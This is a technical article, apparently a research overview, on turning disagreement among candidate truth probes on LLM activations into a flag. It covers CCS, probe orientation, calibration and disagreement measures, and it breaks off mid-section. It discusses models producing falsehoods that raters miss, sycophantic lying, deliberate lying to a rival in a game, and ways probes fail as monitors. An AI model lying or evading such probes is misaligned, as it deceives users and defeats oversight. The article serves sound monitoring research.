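# Turning disagreement among candidate truth probes into one flag

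## Why several truth probes survive, and what a flag should do

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. Researchers build these probes because a model's text doesn't reliably reflect the information inside it. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to produce text that people rate highly may produce falsehoods that the raters cannot spot.

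People who look for a truth probe usually find several candidates, meaning probes that might track the truth and that no test has yet ruled out. Some of these candidates disagree on new questions. Someone who can't tell which of them is right can still treat the disagreement as a warning that an answer needs checking. No published study seems to work this idea out from start to finish for truth probes, so the method has to combine experiments on probes, results about other kinds of classifier, and some arithmetic.

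### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 entries. To test a statement, researchers usually take the activations at the last token, because those activations carry information from the whole sentence.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write this as p = σ(w·h), where h is the list of activations after subtracting the average, w is the list of weights, and σ is the squashing function. Geometrically, w is an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions and is usually called the truth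 direction.

Researchers usually find w by fitting it to statements with known labels, but this doesn't help with questions that nobody can label. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels. It writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two texts form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true. They also end in different words, which causes a large difference in their activations that is unrelated to truth. To remove this difference, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts using their own average.

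Contrast-consistent search (CCS) then looks for a probe whose two outputs behave as the probabilities of opposite claims should. Call them p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training tries to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that output 0.5 for everything would satisfy it, so the second term penalises that way out by asking for at least one output near zero. For example:

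- p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give (0.1)² + (0.2)² = 0.05.
- p⁺ = 0.5 and p⁻ = 0.5 give 0² + (0.5)² = 0.25.

CCS answers the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first case the average is 0.85, a fairly confident "Yes". Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.2 reverses the answer but leaves the loss at 0.05, so the loss does not determine which end of the score means "true".

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and rebalancing its outputs, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Newer label-free methods do better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, against 63% for CCS. CCS is still the natural place to start, because most of the evidence on how many candidate probes a model can supply comes from close analyses of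 CCS.

### Few truth-like features, or many

Any feature that takes opposite values on the two halves of a contrast pair can satisfy the CCS loss, because the loss doesn't refer to truth. Collin Burns discussed this problem in a companion essay, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge …" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022). A future model might have one feature for whether a claim is true and another for whether a human would say it is, and CCS could find either.

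Burns hypothesized that there would be few such truth-like features. A model may benefit from tracking whether people in general would accept a claim, but it would rarely benefit from tracking whether Bill Gates would, unless the prompt calls for it. One could then list the features by finding one, searching for another uncorrelated with it, and so on, and pick the right one. Burns measured the remaining work in bits, where each bit is the answer to a yes-no question that halves the list. He imagined needing one to three bits, for two to eight features, and thought that even ten bits, for 1,024 features, would not be very different.

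Fabien Roger listed probes this way in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023). He trained a CCS probe, then a second whose direction had to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the first, then a third orthogonal to both, and so on for twenty rounds. He used two models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and kept only the datasets on which a probe fitted with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty rounds. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Combinations of these probes were often good probes too, so Roger estimated the missing information at 20 bits or more, one for whether to include each direction.

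He also scored untrained probes with random weights, which averaged about 75% on some easy datasets. This is partly because the scoring rule flips all of a probe's answers if fewer than half are right, so no probe can score below 50%. The rest suggests that true and false texts lie far enough apart in activation space that a randomly placed plane often roughly separates them. An accuracy of 75% on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found anything.

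Burns replied in the comments under Roger's post. He accepted the results but disputed how to count the probes. He cared about how many of them classify statements differently, so if all twenty sort statements into the same two groups, he would count them as one candidate. His best guess was that a great many planes fit between two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space. He added that CCS still beat the random probes by a lot, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth.

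Twenty orthogonal probes can be reading fewer than twenty features, as a toy example from the same discussion shows. In the example, every true statement is at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate classifies perfectly on its own, and the coordinates are all orthogonal, yet the data contain a single feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves a related general result, that the direction along which a model stores a feature can be almost orthogonal to the direction along which a probe reads it.

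Roger also found that removing the single direction that joins the average true activation to the average false one reduced both CCS and label-trained probes to guessing. Burns read this as a sign that there is just one truth-like feature, but the test can't distinguish one feature from two. Another commenter built artificial data with two separate dimensions that each predicted the label, and the same operation ruined classification there too.

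Roger measured accuracy, which cannot settle the dispute either, because Burns was asking how much the probes' errors overlap. Two probes that score 92% and 91% differ on only 1% of questions if the second probe makes all of the first one's errors, but on 17% if they never err on the same question.

### Probes that pass the same test and then part

Other experiments do show candidates that classify differently, and some are easier to dismiss than others. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) reworked CCS to return a ranked list of directions instead of one. One direction stood out on Amazon reviews, and two stood out on COPA, a dataset that asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event. The first COPA direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant and was 53% accurate, while the second was 70% accurate. The two directions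 mean different things, but a modest set of labelled questions would be enough to rule out the first.

In a harder case, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onward. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always scored false statements above true ones. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, was close to 0, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. Someone whose labelled statements contained no negations would find an early-layer probe and a middle-layer probe both excellent, and would have no reason to prefer either.

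In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued that a probe can achieve the best possible CCS loss by tracking any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Such a probe outputs 1 on the "Yes" text and 0 on the "No" text when the question has the property, and the reverse when it lacks it. The two outputs always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. The researchers also proved, for a corrected version of the loss, that flipping a probe's answers on any set of questions leaves its loss unchanged. They note that these results show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them.

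To test what CCS training does find, they appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and trained probes on Chinchilla-70B's activations. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive dropped to chance, and many of them separated the two words perfectly.

A subtler experiment is closer to the cases a flag has to handle. The prompt showed a character called Alice sorting texts by topic. She answered correctly except on texts about companies, which she always mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer, while the others mostly predicted the real topic. The probes differed only in their random starting weights and did well on the other topics, so nearly all of them would have passed a test that had no texts about companies.

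Farquhar and colleagues rejected the few-features hypothesis for the same reason. A model can predict much of the text on the internet more easily if it represents what a given political group, culture or famous person believes, and each such viewpoint would satisfy the same consistency rules as knowledge does. They cautioned that in a version of their experiment where the prompt stated Alice's opinion outright, the probes might only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

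There is some direct evidence that models represent viewpoints separately. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes linear probes on Mistral-7B that estimate a belief from one agent's perspective. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that, in stories where a character misses something the reader sees, such probes could separately recover what the character believed and what was actually true.

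Whether a simulated viewpoint can pull a truth probe off course is another matter. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted models to play historical figures and found that the output changed while the truth probe's scores barely did. A probe for what the figure would have endorsed was almost exactly orthogonal to the truth probe. Given the toy example above, the right angle alone proves little, but the stable scores are good news for probes that people fit to labelled facts. Viewpoints look like a worse problem for label-free methods such as CCS. (Sturgeon and colleagues add that their probe may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.)

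In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give the fullest picture so far. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B and with several domains of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction, ethics and various forms of lying. They trained on all domains at once, removing each direction before looking for the next, and found five mutually orthogonal directions that classified well in every domain. They then removed the directions that domains share and fitted new ones to single domains. These new directions were accurate in their own domain but near chance in the others. One model can therefore contain both general and narrow truth directions, which gives some support to both Burns and his critics.

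Probes trained on any one of the five ordinary kinds of truth worked on the other four, but scored an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its earlier answer to match the user's. A probe trained on every domain, including sycophancy, did well on all of them. Someone testing only on ordinary facts would see little difference between this probe and the others.

Ying and colleagues also offer a better way to tell whether two directions are the same in practice. The ordinary angle between two probes accounted for 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, while an angle that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it accounted for 98%. This second measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which is close to what Burns had asked for.

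### What the flag reports

Picking the best of several candidate probes takes trusted labels, meaning true/false labels on statements that people can check reliably, and these must include statements on which the candidates disagree. In the Alice experiment, no number of labels on animals and films would have settled the choice, but one or two on companies might have. The user does not know in advance that the candidates disagree about companies, and on hard questions there may be no trusted labels available.

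A flag asks for less. For each statement, the reported answer is the side that most candidates take. The flag is a mark on that answer which says "do not trust this without checking", and it goes up when the candidates differ by more than some set amount. Nobody has to know which candidate is right. There are four possible outcomes, shown here with made-up counts for 1,000 statements:

| | Reported answer is right | Reported answer is wrong |
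|---|---|---|
| Flag goes up | False alarm (90) | Error caught (60) |
| No flag | Right answer passes (810) | Miss (40) |

A false alarm is a flag on a statement whose reported answer is right. The false-alarm rate is the share of such statements that get a flag, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. A miss occurs when a statement whose reported answer is wrong gets no flag. Someone has to check the 150 flagged answers, of which 60 are wrong. Among the 850 answers that pass, the error rate is 4.7%, down from the original 10%. Whether this reduction is worth the checking depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm an error does.

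Flagging disagreement limits how many errors are missed. Suppose one candidate is right on 99% of statements, but nobody knows which one. If the flag goes up whenever the candidates disagree, an error is missed only when all of them are wrong, including the good one. That can happen on at most 1% of statements, however bad the other candidates are. But bad candidates cause false alarms when they dissent from a right answer, so it helps to remove weak ones first.

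Averaging gives no such guarantee. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) pooled up to 256 label-free probes in the hope that at least one would be right, and found that this helped only in part. They combined the scores in a weighted sum, where the other probes can outweigh a single correct one. A flag raised whenever any probe disagrees would keep that probe's dissent visible.

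No such flag can catch an error that every candidate shares. If the two earlier probes, with accuracies of 92% and 91%, differ on 17% of questions, they are never wrong together, and the flag catches every error. If they differ on only 1%, they are wrong together on 8%, and the flag is nearly useless. So if Burns was right and Roger's twenty probes all sort statements the same way, choosing among them isn't hard, but their agreement is hardly more informative than one probe's answer.

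Shared errors of this kind do occur. Canavan and colleagues ran a range of methods on political statements from a fact-checking website, with prompts that asked whether each statement was correct. Every method except pooled probes of one type gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. If all the candidates follow political leaning, they can agree on a wrong label, and no flag would be raised.

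## Making the probes' outputs comparable

Disagreement between two candidates is a useful warning only if their outputs mean the same thing, which they usually don't when the probes were trained separately. A score of 0.9 can mean "true" for one candidate and "false" for another. Candidates may also have different thresholds for "true", or one may give scores near 0 and 1 where the others stay close to 0.5. These mismatches create disagreement unrelated to whether the statement is true. Three adjustments deal with them: orientation (which end of the score means "true"), the zero point (where "true" begins) and scale (how a score becomes a probability).

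### Which end means "true"

CCS training leaves to chance whether a probe's high output means true or false. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test set and kept the better result, so their 71.2% accuracy assumes the right orientation is known. Choosing the orientation this way is reasonable for finding out what the activations contain, but it requires labels, so it is impossible for unlabelled questions.

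The simplest remedy is to try the probe on a few trusted labels and reverse it if it gets most of them wrong. Suppose the probe is 80% accurate when it is the right way round, and there are five labels. The rule fails if the probe gets at most two of them right, which has probability

0.2⁵ + 5(0.8)(0.2)⁴ + 10(0.8)²(0.2)³ = 0.058.

A 5.8% risk may sound acceptable for one probe, but it adds up quickly over ten:

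| Trusted labels | A given probe ends up reversed | At least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 45% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 1% |

The last column assumes that the ten probes make independent errors. If they all make the same errors, the risk with five labels is again 5.8%, but any reversal affects all ten. Weak probes need many more labels. At 60% accuracy, 21 labels still leave a 17% chance of reversing the probe.

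One reversed probe is enough to ruin a unanimity rule, which raises a flag whenever any candidate differs from the rest. Suppose nine candidates agree on the right answer and the tenth is an 80%-accurate probe that has been reversed. It contradicts the other nine about 80% of the time, so the rule flags at least four in five right answers. A better probe does more damage when reversed, because one that would be 99% accurate the right way round contradicts the others on nearly every answer. The few answers that pass are the ones the tenth probe would have disputed if it had been the right way round, so they most needed checking.

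The research group EleutherAI also used labels to orient its probes, but chose the orientation with the higher AUROC instead of the higher accuracy. This is sensible because AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks statements. A probe with a badly placed zero point might classify every statement as true, and its accuracy on five labeled statements would then just be the fraction of them that are true.

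Unlabelled statements can often show whether one of two probes is reversed relative to the other, with its "true" and "false" outputs swapped. Two 80%-accurate probes with independent errors agree on 68% of statements (0.8² + 0.2²) if neither is reversed, and on 32% if one is. A thousand unlabelled statements are easily enough to distinguish these cases. For two 55%-accurate probes, the figures are 50.5% and 49.5%, and a thousand statements are too few to tell them apart.

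Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, turned this idea into a general method for yes-no classifiers. They write each output as +1 or −1 and assume that the classifiers err independently once the true answer is given. The covariance between the outputs of classifiers i and j is then

qᵢⱼ = (2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − d²).

Here π is a classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones), and d is the share of statements that are true minus the share that are false. A reversed probe has π below 0.5, so its covariance with any correctly oriented probe is negative. The covariances between all pairs therefore separate the candidates into two groups with opposite orientations.

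The covariances between candidates don't show which group is right, because reversing every candidate leaves them unchanged. Parisi and colleagues settle this by assuming that most of the classifiers beat chance. That assumption suits classifiers trained on labels, but it holds only about half the time for CCS probes with random orientations. For these probes, it works better to line the candidates up with each other and then use a few trusted labels to orient their majority vote. With nine independent 80%-accurate probes, the majority vote is 98% accurate, and using five labels would reverse the group less than once in 10,000 tries. If the probes share all their errors, the risk rises to 5.8%. A reversed group is hard to notice, because the candidates agree as much as before even though most of the reported answers are wrong.

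Agreement can mislead when some candidates track something other than truth. Parisi and colleagues call such a group a cartel. The covariance between a cartel member and an ordinary classifier contains the factor 2π_c − 1, where π_c is how accurately the cartel's target predicts the truth. If the target is unrelated to the truth, the covariance is zero and agreement can't be used to orient the probes. If the target tends to be the opposite of the truth on the statements used, orienting probes by agreement reverses some that were already correct. This could happen with the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues, which come out reversed on negated sentences. Orienting them by agreement on those sentences would hide the disagreement that a flag should report. It is safer to orient each candidate once, on varied statements, and then keep that orientation fixed.

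Logic can be used to work out which side of a probe means "true" without any labels. Swapping "true" and "false" everywhere leaves the rule for negation intact, but it turns the rule for "and" into the rule for "or". Burns and colleagues proposed using this difference. Suppose a probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" on opposite sides. If one statement is true and the other false, joining them with "and" gives a false sentence, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The probe's "false" side is therefore the side where it puts the "and" sentence. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

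Suppose the probe is 80% accurate on both simple and compound sentences, its errors are independent, and half of the simple statements are true. One "and" sentence then indicates the probe's correct orientation about 70% of the time. That is less than the 80% from a trusted label, but nobody has to check whether the sentence is true. A majority vote over 51 "and" sentences would be wrong roughly once in a thousand tries.

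In practice, the probe may not work on compound sentences. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on labelled simple statements. On Llama-3.1-8B, all four beat chance on "and" and "or" sentences, but did notably better on "and" for three of the six topics. The evidence is weaker for label-free probes such as CCS. *CCS on compound sentences* describes about 500 evaluations in which CCS probes mostly failed to carry over between simple and compound sentences on Llama 2 70B, and did somewhat better on Llama 3 70B. A probe that gives longer sentences higher scores would get all 51 tests wrong in the same way. Comparing each "and" sentence with the "or" sentence made from the same parts removes that problem. Passing this test still doesn't show that the probe tracks truth, since a probe for one person's beliefs could pass it too.

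We can't determine a probe's orientation by pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the model becomes more likely to write true things. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tried this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* and found that the same push made correct continuations more likely at some layers and less likely at others.

### Where "true" begins

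Two probes with the same orientation can still put the border between "false" and "true" in different places. One common cause is an unbalanced training set. Many probes subtract the average activation and then treat zero as the border. Suppose true statements score around +1 and false ones around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If half the training statements are true, the average is 0, and only 2.3% of true statements fall on the wrong side of the border. If 80% are true, the average and the border both move to 0.6, and 21% of true statements fall on the wrong side.

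Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe to labels, errs in the other direction if it has an adjustable constant. Trained on the same 80% mixture, it gives a probability of 80% to a statement whose activations fit both labels equally well. If half of the new statements are true, subtracting log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 from the score before converting it to a probability corrects this. Two candidates trained on the same data can therefore have boundaries shifted in opposite directions, which is enough to make them disagree about borderline statements.

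Balancing the training set, as Burns and colleagues did, avoids both problems. When they asked the model directly, they also moved the threshold between "true" and "false" until half the answers fell on each side. This raised accuracy by about 5% on average, but it worked only because their test sets were balanced too. If 80% of statements are true and the rule forces half the verdicts to be "false", at least 30% of all verdicts are wrong.

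So we need to know roughly what share of the new statements is true. Trusted labels on a random sample of 25 statements give this share with a standard error of up to ten percentage points. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) instead estimates it from several classifiers' votes on unlabelled data, and the estimate's error should shrink as the number of classifiers grows. Like the covariance method, this assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent, which is unlikely for probes that read the same activations.

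Every candidate should also get its threshold by the same rule. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for its probes and tuned thresholds for the rival methods. This didn't weaken its conclusion, because tuning could only help the rivals and the probes still outperformed them. In a disagreement flag, however, mixing fixed and tuned thresholds would produce false alarms.

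### Turning scores into probabilities

If the flag uses only which side of zero each candidate's score falls on, only the zero points need to be comparable. Comparing how confident the candidates are also requires a common scale, which neither raw scores nor scores squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 provide. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example of a probe that scores "Paris is in France" at 5.2 and "Paris is in Belarus" at 0.1. The numbers don't show how often statements with such scores are true, and squeezing them doesn't change that.

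CCS makes probes' outputs even harder to compare. Schouten and Bloem point out that the length of the weight vector has no effect on a probe's accuracy, but the second term of the loss keeps falling as outputs become more extreme and would reach its minimum only at infinite scores. The confidence of a CCS probe therefore depends partly on when training stopped. Suppose a probe gives a statement a score of 1, which becomes a probability of 0.73. A copy with weights four times as long gives 0.98. The two probes rank all statements in the same order and classify each one the same way, but their probabilities for this one differ by 0.25. Burns and colleagues left the calibration of CCS to future work.

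A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. Platt scaling and temperature scaling use labels to improve calibration. Converting scores to ranks needs no labels, but it gives only a common scale, not a probability. In the table, s is the raw score and σ is the squashing function.

| Method | Formula | Labels needed | What it destroys |
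|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | p = σ(a·s + b) | At least 100 | The original zero point, and most of the variation in a weak probe's outputs |
| Temperature scaling | p = σ(s/T) | At least 50 | Only the original confidence, but it leaves a wrong zero point uncorrected |
| Ranks | r = share of reference statements with a lower score | None | The zero point, the distances between scores and the share of true statements |

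The label counts are the fewest that could bring the standard error of a probability down to about five percentage points. Near the decision boundary, Platt scaling with n labels has a standard error of at least 0.5/√n, the same as estimating a fair coin's bias from n tosses. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it needs about half as many labels. Real datasets need more because labels on easy statements carry little information. All the candidate probes can share the same labelled statements, so ten probes don't need ten times as many.

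Temperature scaling and Platt scaling can both fail badly with too few labels. With 20 labelled examples, a 95%-accurate probe has a 36% chance of classifying them all correctly. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, which makes every probability 0 or 1. Platt scaling can fail in the same way, so software often softens the labels slightly or penalises large values of a.

If *a* is negative, Platt scaling reverses the probe, so it can fix orientation, zero point and scale in one step. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for training such probes, uses Platt parameters to avoid the sign ambiguity of CCS. If a probe is nearly useless, *a* is close to zero and all the probe's outputs are close to the overall share of true statements. If that share is 80%, the probe labels every statement true. This prevents many false alarms, but the probe also stops contributing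 to the flag, and a user might not notice.

Ranks are useful because they don't change when a probe's scores are stretched or shifted. But they require a large set of unlabelled reference statements, and a rank of 0.5 marks the median statement, not an even chance of truth. If 80% of statements are true, the border between true and false belongs at a rank of 0.2. Ranks also exaggerate small differences. If half of the statements are true, and two probes separate true from false perfectly but order the true ones independently, each true statement can rank anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Its two ranks then differ by about 0.17 on average, even though the probes never disagree about an answer. Giving all the probes' scores the same variance also needs no labels, but Canavan and colleagues found that it made their ensemble worse.

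Bao and colleagues tested how well calibrated truth probes are. They trained four kinds of probe on simple factual statements and tested them on exam and trivia questions: logistic regression, a small neural network, a support vector machine (SVM, which separates two classes by the widest gap) and a mass-mean probe (which uses the line between the average true and average false activation). To measure calibration, they sorted the outputs into ten equal groups and compared the average probability in each group with the share of answers that were right.

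The SVM was the most accurate and best calibrated probe. But Bao and colleagues applied Platt scaling only to the SVM, since an SVM doesn't produce probabilities by itself, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the probe from that of the scaling. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally made the probes more accurate, but of the four probes only the SVM became better calibrated, and only on the trivia questions. In several tests with reading passages, accuracy rose while calibration got worse, which Bao and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. A scale fitted to labelled plain statements may therefore not hold for other kinds of question.

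Even a well-calibrated probe may separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. When Bao and colleagues used the SVM to filter trivia answers, it classified 80% of them as true, although only 55% were right. This can happen without a misplaced zero point if the probe gives many answers probabilities only a little above 0.5. Of the answers it classified as true, 64% were right, as one would expect from a calibrated probe of this kind, but it still accepted about 65% of the wrong answers. Raising the threshold until the probe accepted only 55% of all answers would reject some of these wrong answers, but also some right ones.

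### Statements that are neither true nor false

All of these adjustments assume that every statement is either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested statements about invented things, which are neither, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their method, sAwMIL, trains separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither". It reads the activations at every token, instead of only the last one, and learns which tokens carry the signal. It then scales and shifts each probe's score separately, as Platt scaling does, and converts the three results into probabilities that add up to one.

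These probabilities are still not calibrated, so sAwMIL uses another set of labelled statements to find the normal range of outputs, and gives no answer when the output for a new statement falls outside it. On word definitions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it correctly classified 98% of the "neither" statements. A probe based on the difference between average activations correctly classified 7%, even with a similar option to treat unusual scores as "neither". It labelled 62% of the "neither" statements false and 31% true.

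Candidates can therefore agree on an answer to a question that has none, without raising the disagreement flag. A "neither" probe could catch such cases before the comparison starts. Training one takes a lot of data (the word-definition set has 8,500 statements), although invented names are easy to produce and need no expert to check them. The probe might also be detecting unfamiliar words, and would then miss a meaningless claim made of ordinary ones.

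### A check before any comparison

Before comparing the candidate probes, it is worth testing each one on labelled statements that were not used to orient or scale it. These should include every kind of sentence the flag will be used on, such as plain and negated ones. An AUROC below 0.5 on every kind suggests that the probe is reversed. If the AUROC is below 0.5 on only one kind, reversing the probe would improve results on that kind but worsen them on the others.

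In Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), language models played a game in which they had to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In one version, two probes were both perfect on conversations with allies, but when both were tested on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so one can't tell from those labels which of the two a probe tracks. These probes really do differ, and the flag should show their disagreement. If labels exist for both kinds of conversation, one can also train a probe on the mixture. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, this raised the AUROC with rivals from 0.006 to 1.000.

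A low score can also come simply from memorised wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a classifier that was given only the text of sentences about cities, with no activations. It scored 0.35, well below chance, on copies of those sentences with "not" inserted, because it had memorised pairs of cities and countries and the "not" reversed their labels.

AUROC is very noisy on small test sets. With five true and five false statements, a probe with random scores will have an AUROC between about 0.12 and 0.88 in 95% of cases. More labels reduce this noise, but even directions chosen at random can separate some sets of statements well. In one small comparison in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), random directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. Scoring a few hundred random directions on the same labelled statements takes little compute and shows how far from 0.5 a candidate's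 AUROC must be before it is evidence of the candidate's orientation.

The last test needs no extra labels. It multiplies one candidate's weights by −3, adds a constant to its score, and puts this altered copy through the same adjustments as the original. Both should then produce the same outputs. If they don't, the adjustments themselves are creating disagreement, which will cause false alarms.

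## Sign disagreement, probability gaps and other measures

Once the candidates' outputs are comparable, they can be combined into a disagreement score, a single number per statement that measures how far the candidates differ. Some scores count the candidates' true-or-false verdicts and others compare their probabilities, and the two kinds can conflict. For example, two candidates that give a statement probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 reach opposite verdicts with a gap of only 0.02, while two that give it 0.95 and 0.60 reach the same verdict despite a gap of 0.35.

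### Five measures on four statements

Suppose n candidates give a statement the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of being true, with average p̄. A candidate's verdict is "true" if its probability is at least 0.5. Five ways to score the disagreement are:

- Sign disagreement is 1 if the lowest probability is below 0.5 and the highest is 0.5 or more. Otherwise it is 0.
- The minority vote is min(t, n − t)/n, where t is the number of "true" verdicts.
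- The probability gap is max pᵢ − min pᵢ.
- The standard deviation is √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²/n).
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence is H(p̄) − ΣH(pᵢ)/n, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The divergence is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy. If every candidate gives 0.5, both terms are 1 and the divergence is 0, because the candidates are unsure but agree. If half of them give 0 and half give 1, the average is again 0.5, but each candidate's entropy is 0, so the divergence is 1 bit.

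The table applies these measures to four invented statements and five candidates. The reported answer is "true" for all four.

| Statement | Probabilities of "true" | Minority vote | Gap | Standard deviation | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | .55 .48 .52 .51 .53 | 1 of 5 | .07 | .02 | .002 |
| S2 | .95 .90 .60 .92 .88 | 0 of 5 | .35 | .13 | .08 |
| S3 | .93 .90 .91 .12 .88 | 1 of 5 | .81 | .31 | .35 |
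| S4 | .97 .94 .96 .95 .93 | 0 of 5 | .04 | .01 | .003 |

Sign disagreement flags S1 and S3, because each has one candidate with a probability below 0.5. The gap, the standard deviation and the divergence are all much larger for S2 than for S1. In S1 the candidate below 0.5 gives 0.48, so a small shift in its zero point would reverse its verdict and end the disagreement. In S2 all the verdicts are "true", but the chance of error is 5% according to one candidate and 40% according to another. That difference matters to someone deciding how far to rely on the verdict, though not to someone who only wants the verdict itself.

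The minority vote can't distinguish S1 from S3. In S1, every candidate gives a probability near 0.5. In S3, four candidates give about 0.9 and the fifth gives 0.12, so at least one candidate is badly wrong whether the statement is true or false.

The gap and the standard deviation put these four statements in the same order, but they can rank other statements differently. If four candidates give 0.90 and one gives 0.52, the gap is 0.38 and the standard deviation is 0.15. If three give 0.90 and two give 0.55, the gap is smaller (0.35) but the standard deviation is larger (0.17). The gap depends only on the highest and lowest probabilities, so a single bad probe can determine it. A single outlier raises the standard deviation less as the number of other candidates that agree grows, even if the outlier is the good probe.

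The divergence ranks S4 above S1, while the gap and the standard deviation rank S1 above S4. When the candidates differ only slightly, the divergence is approximately

s²/(2 ln 2 · p̄(1 − p̄)),

where s is the standard deviation. The factor p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.25 when the average is 0.5 but only about 0.05 when it is 0.95, so the same standard deviation gives about five times the divergence near the top of the scale. There is a good reason for this. Going from 0.93 to 0.97 more than halves the chance that the statement is false, while going from 0.48 to 0.55 barely changes it.

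The divergence can be higher for two candidates that agree on the verdict than for two that disagree, which a flag should avoid. For example, it is 0.057 bits for candidates at 0.99 and 0.85, about twice the 0.029 bits for candidates at 0.60 and 0.40. It also relies on calibration near 0 and 1, where calibration is hardest to check, because it takes a few hundred labelled statements to tell a 1% error rate from a 3% one.

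The divergence formula does help explain S1. Rearranged, it shows that the entropy of the average probability equals the candidates' average entropy plus their divergence. For S1 the total is almost exactly 1 bit, the maximum, and divergence contributes only 0.002 bits. The rest comes from the candidates' individual uncertainty, because they all give probabilities close to 0.5. If those probabilities are calibrated, the reported answer to a statement like S1 is wrong almost half the time, yet every measure that compares probabilities gives such a statement a low score.

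### Query by committee

The vote and divergence measures come from active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label next. In 1992 Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed a method called query by committee. A simple version picks two classifiers at random from all those that fit the labels collected so far, and has an example labeled whenever the two disagree on it. Either label rules out one of them. Similarly, when candidate truth probes give different verdicts on a statement, checking it always yields evidence against at least one of them.

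Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, first published in 1999, extended the method to larger committees and to classifiers that output probabilities. They measured disagreement by vote entropy:

D = −(1/log min(k, c)) Σ (V/k) log(V/k).

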